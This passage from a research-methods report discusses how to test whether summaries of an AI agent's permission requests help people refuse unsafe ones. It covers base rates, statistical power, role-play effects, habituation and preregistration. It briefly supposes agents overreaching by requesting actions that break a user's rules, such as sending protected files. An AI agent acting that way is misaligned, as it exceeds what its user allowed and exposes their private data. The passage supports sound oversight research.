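The rates themselves would probably change. Someone who expects half of all requests to be unsafe has good reason to refuse when in doubt, but someone who expects one in a hundred does not. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best criterion. In simplified form, a person should refuse when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an unsafe request as from a harmless one:

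β = (share of harmless requests ÷ share of unsafe requests) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of an unsafe approval)

Suppose an unsafe approval is ten times as bad as a needless refusal. If half the requests in a test are unsafe, β is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If only 10 in 1,000 are unsafe, β is 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, so the same person should demand 99 times stronger evidence before refusing. At that lower rate, people who followed the formula exactly and were as sensitive as the Ledger's volunteers would approve about 66% of unsafe requests and refuse only 1.5% of harmless ones. With the conventional prompt's lower sensitivity, they would approve about 88% of unsafe requests. People don't actually calculate like this, but the example shows how a summary could still help even if the study's 24.2% no longer applied.

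People also become worse at spotting things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

Researchers often use equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases because they get more useful decisions from each person. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people recognise fraudulent emails, used 45 fraudulent and 45 genuine messages. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe, a person would have to judge about 600 requests to see six unsafe ones. This would take about five and a half hours at the Ledger's median of 33 seconds each, but spread over a month it would be only 20 requests a day.

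### How many people a study needs

The most informative comparison is also the hardest to make. People approved 32.5% of unsafe requests with the log and 24.2% with the Ledger. Suppose those are the true rates, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.325 × 0.675 + 0.242 × 0.758] ÷ (0.325 − 0.242)² ≈ 460

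Six decisions by one person are not independent, because a careless person tends to be careless each time. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the researcher has to multiply the total by:

1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2

Each group then needs about 920 decisions, or 153 people making six each. This assumes a correlation of 0.2; at 0.4, each group would need 230 people. Giving each person 12 unsafe requests, with the correlation still at 0.2, would only reduce the number to about 122 people, and they would be more tired.

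The Ledger study had 20 people per group. By the same calculation, it had about a 95% chance of detecting the difference between the conventional prompt and the Ledger, but only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference between the log and the Ledger.

Studies of this size are common in the field. In *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, Groß (2020) examined 431 statistical tests from studies published between 2006 and 2016. Almost none of the studies had enough participants to detect small effects reliably. After allowing for small studies' tendency to exaggerate effects, Groß estimated a typical effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.40), which counts as small. The difference between the log and the Ledger is about 0.23 on the same scale, which is ordinary for this kind of research.

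The exaggeration arises because a small study can reach statistical significance only if its result happens to be large, and significant results are easier to publish. Researchers who plan around a published result may therefore recruit too few people. If the true difference between the log and the Ledger were half the observed difference, each group would need about 640 people.

Showing that a summary does little harm to legitimate approvals takes even more people. If the true rate is 87.5% with both screens, ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points requires about 180 people per group, using a one-sided 5% test and the same assumptions about power and correlation.

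### Consequences that matter to participants

People may take less care when they are playing a character than when they are at risk themselves. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested this with 67 customers of one bank. Some logged in to their own accounts, while others played a doctor with an account the researchers had made. The researchers removed signs that the connection was secure, then replaced the password page with a browser warning. Of the people whose responses they could verify, 22 of 35 role-players (63%) still entered the password after the warning, compared with 8 of 22 people (36%) using their own accounts.

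The groups were small. One of the two role-playing groups had instructions that mentioned security, but its members were no more careful than the other role-players. People using their own accounts were significantly more careful than the group with the security instructions and than all the role-players combined, but their difference from the other role-playing group alone was not statistically significant. This is still a reason to doubt the exact approval rates in agent studies that use invented accounts. Schechter and colleagues point out that role-playing is less of a problem for comparing two screens, because both groups play the same role.

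For the household assistant, people could connect their own mailbox to a test version that holds every outgoing message instead of sending it. Each person would first name some files that must not leave, so the researcher would know which requests broke that person's rules. To keep such a study ethical, researchers could follow Schechter and colleagues, who deceived people only into thinking they were less secure than they really were. Their software never recorded passwords, and they explained the deception afterwards.

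A cheaper option is to pay people for each errand the assistant completes and deduct money for each leak. They then earn less if they grant too few permissions or too many, though losing a dollar is not much like having a stranger read your medical letters.

The instructions can also make people more careful than usual. Wu and colleagues asked participants about their privacy concerns before the main questions, and included a warning about unnecessary data with every permission decision. That may be a reasonable way to learn what people prefer when they think about it, but a household user answering the school gets no such reminder.

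### Weeks of prompts

Summaries need to be tested in long studies like the one Vance and colleagues ran. They built an app store, and 102 students used it on their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students chose, installed and ranked three apps. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording audio at any time. They also pretended that the store was independent, so that the students would believe the apps might be dangerous.

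The students saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. At first, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance rejected 76%. The students had passed a quiz on the four forbidden permissions before they started, so they probably rejected fewer apps because they were paying less attention, not because they misunderstood the permissions.

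A summary that works on the first day could later fail in the same way. The researcher should compare the summary with the log on both the total number of unsafe approvals and how fast they increase. The summary's wording changes with each request, which may help hold people's attention, but its layout would still become familiar.

Violations were unrealistically common even in this study, where 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission. The researchers also left out 32 of the original 134 students because they did not take part beyond the first week. With similar losses, a study that needs 153 people per group would have to start with about 200 in each.

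A shorter test may be enough to choose between designs. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues followed people for five days in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017) and concluded that single-session studies are a valid substitute for longer ones. But they used brain scans and eye movements, which show how attention fades but not how many dangerous requests people will approve after three weeks.

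Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* used a 10-minute test of 40 emails, scored with d′, and simulated phishing emails sent to the same people over 30 days. A similar study could test whether people who do well with a summary of an agent's permissions in the laboratory also do well at home.

### Recruiting non-experts

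Many of these studies relied on participants who were easy to recruit. Students made up 91% of the sample in the bank study, and the average age in the app-store study was 22. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* is a better model for recruitment because its study was open to American adults aged 18 to 90 who did not work in the software industry.

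Excluding software workers does not guarantee a sample of beginners, because people who sign up for paid online studies are probably comfortable with computers. The researcher could add a short quiz about agents and report low scorers' results separately. Recruiting through libraries, as Momenzadeh and colleagues did for their app-store experiment, would reach some people who never join online panels. A summary meant for people with limited literacy needs testing with them too, perhaps with the questions read aloud.

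### Deciding the analysis in advance

A researcher who measures five outcomes across several screens could easily find an apparent improvement by chance. Groß found that 54% of the statistical tests in the security studies were significant as reported, but only 38% remained significant after correcting for the number of tests in each study.

Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes why other fields adopted it. In a large project that repeated published psychology studies, 97% of the originals had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large.

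The plan for testing a consequence summary should name one main comparison, such as how many unsafe approvals people give when they see the summary versus a log of the same facts. It should also state how large a drop in legitimate approvals would be acceptable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* was preregistered but did not set this limit, so it could not claim that its designs were equally good at letting required actions through. The plan also needs a rule for excluding people who drop out or answer carelessly, because the researcher might otherwise choose whichever rule favours the summary.

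Even a preregistered result needs repeating, but researchers in this field seldom repeat studies. Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, searched 13 conferences and workshops and found only 24 papers from 2016 to 2025 that repeated an earlier user study. None was an exact repeat, and readers often had trouble working out what the researchers had changed. Anyone testing a summary can make their test easier to repeat by publishing the screens, requests and comprehension questions along with the results.
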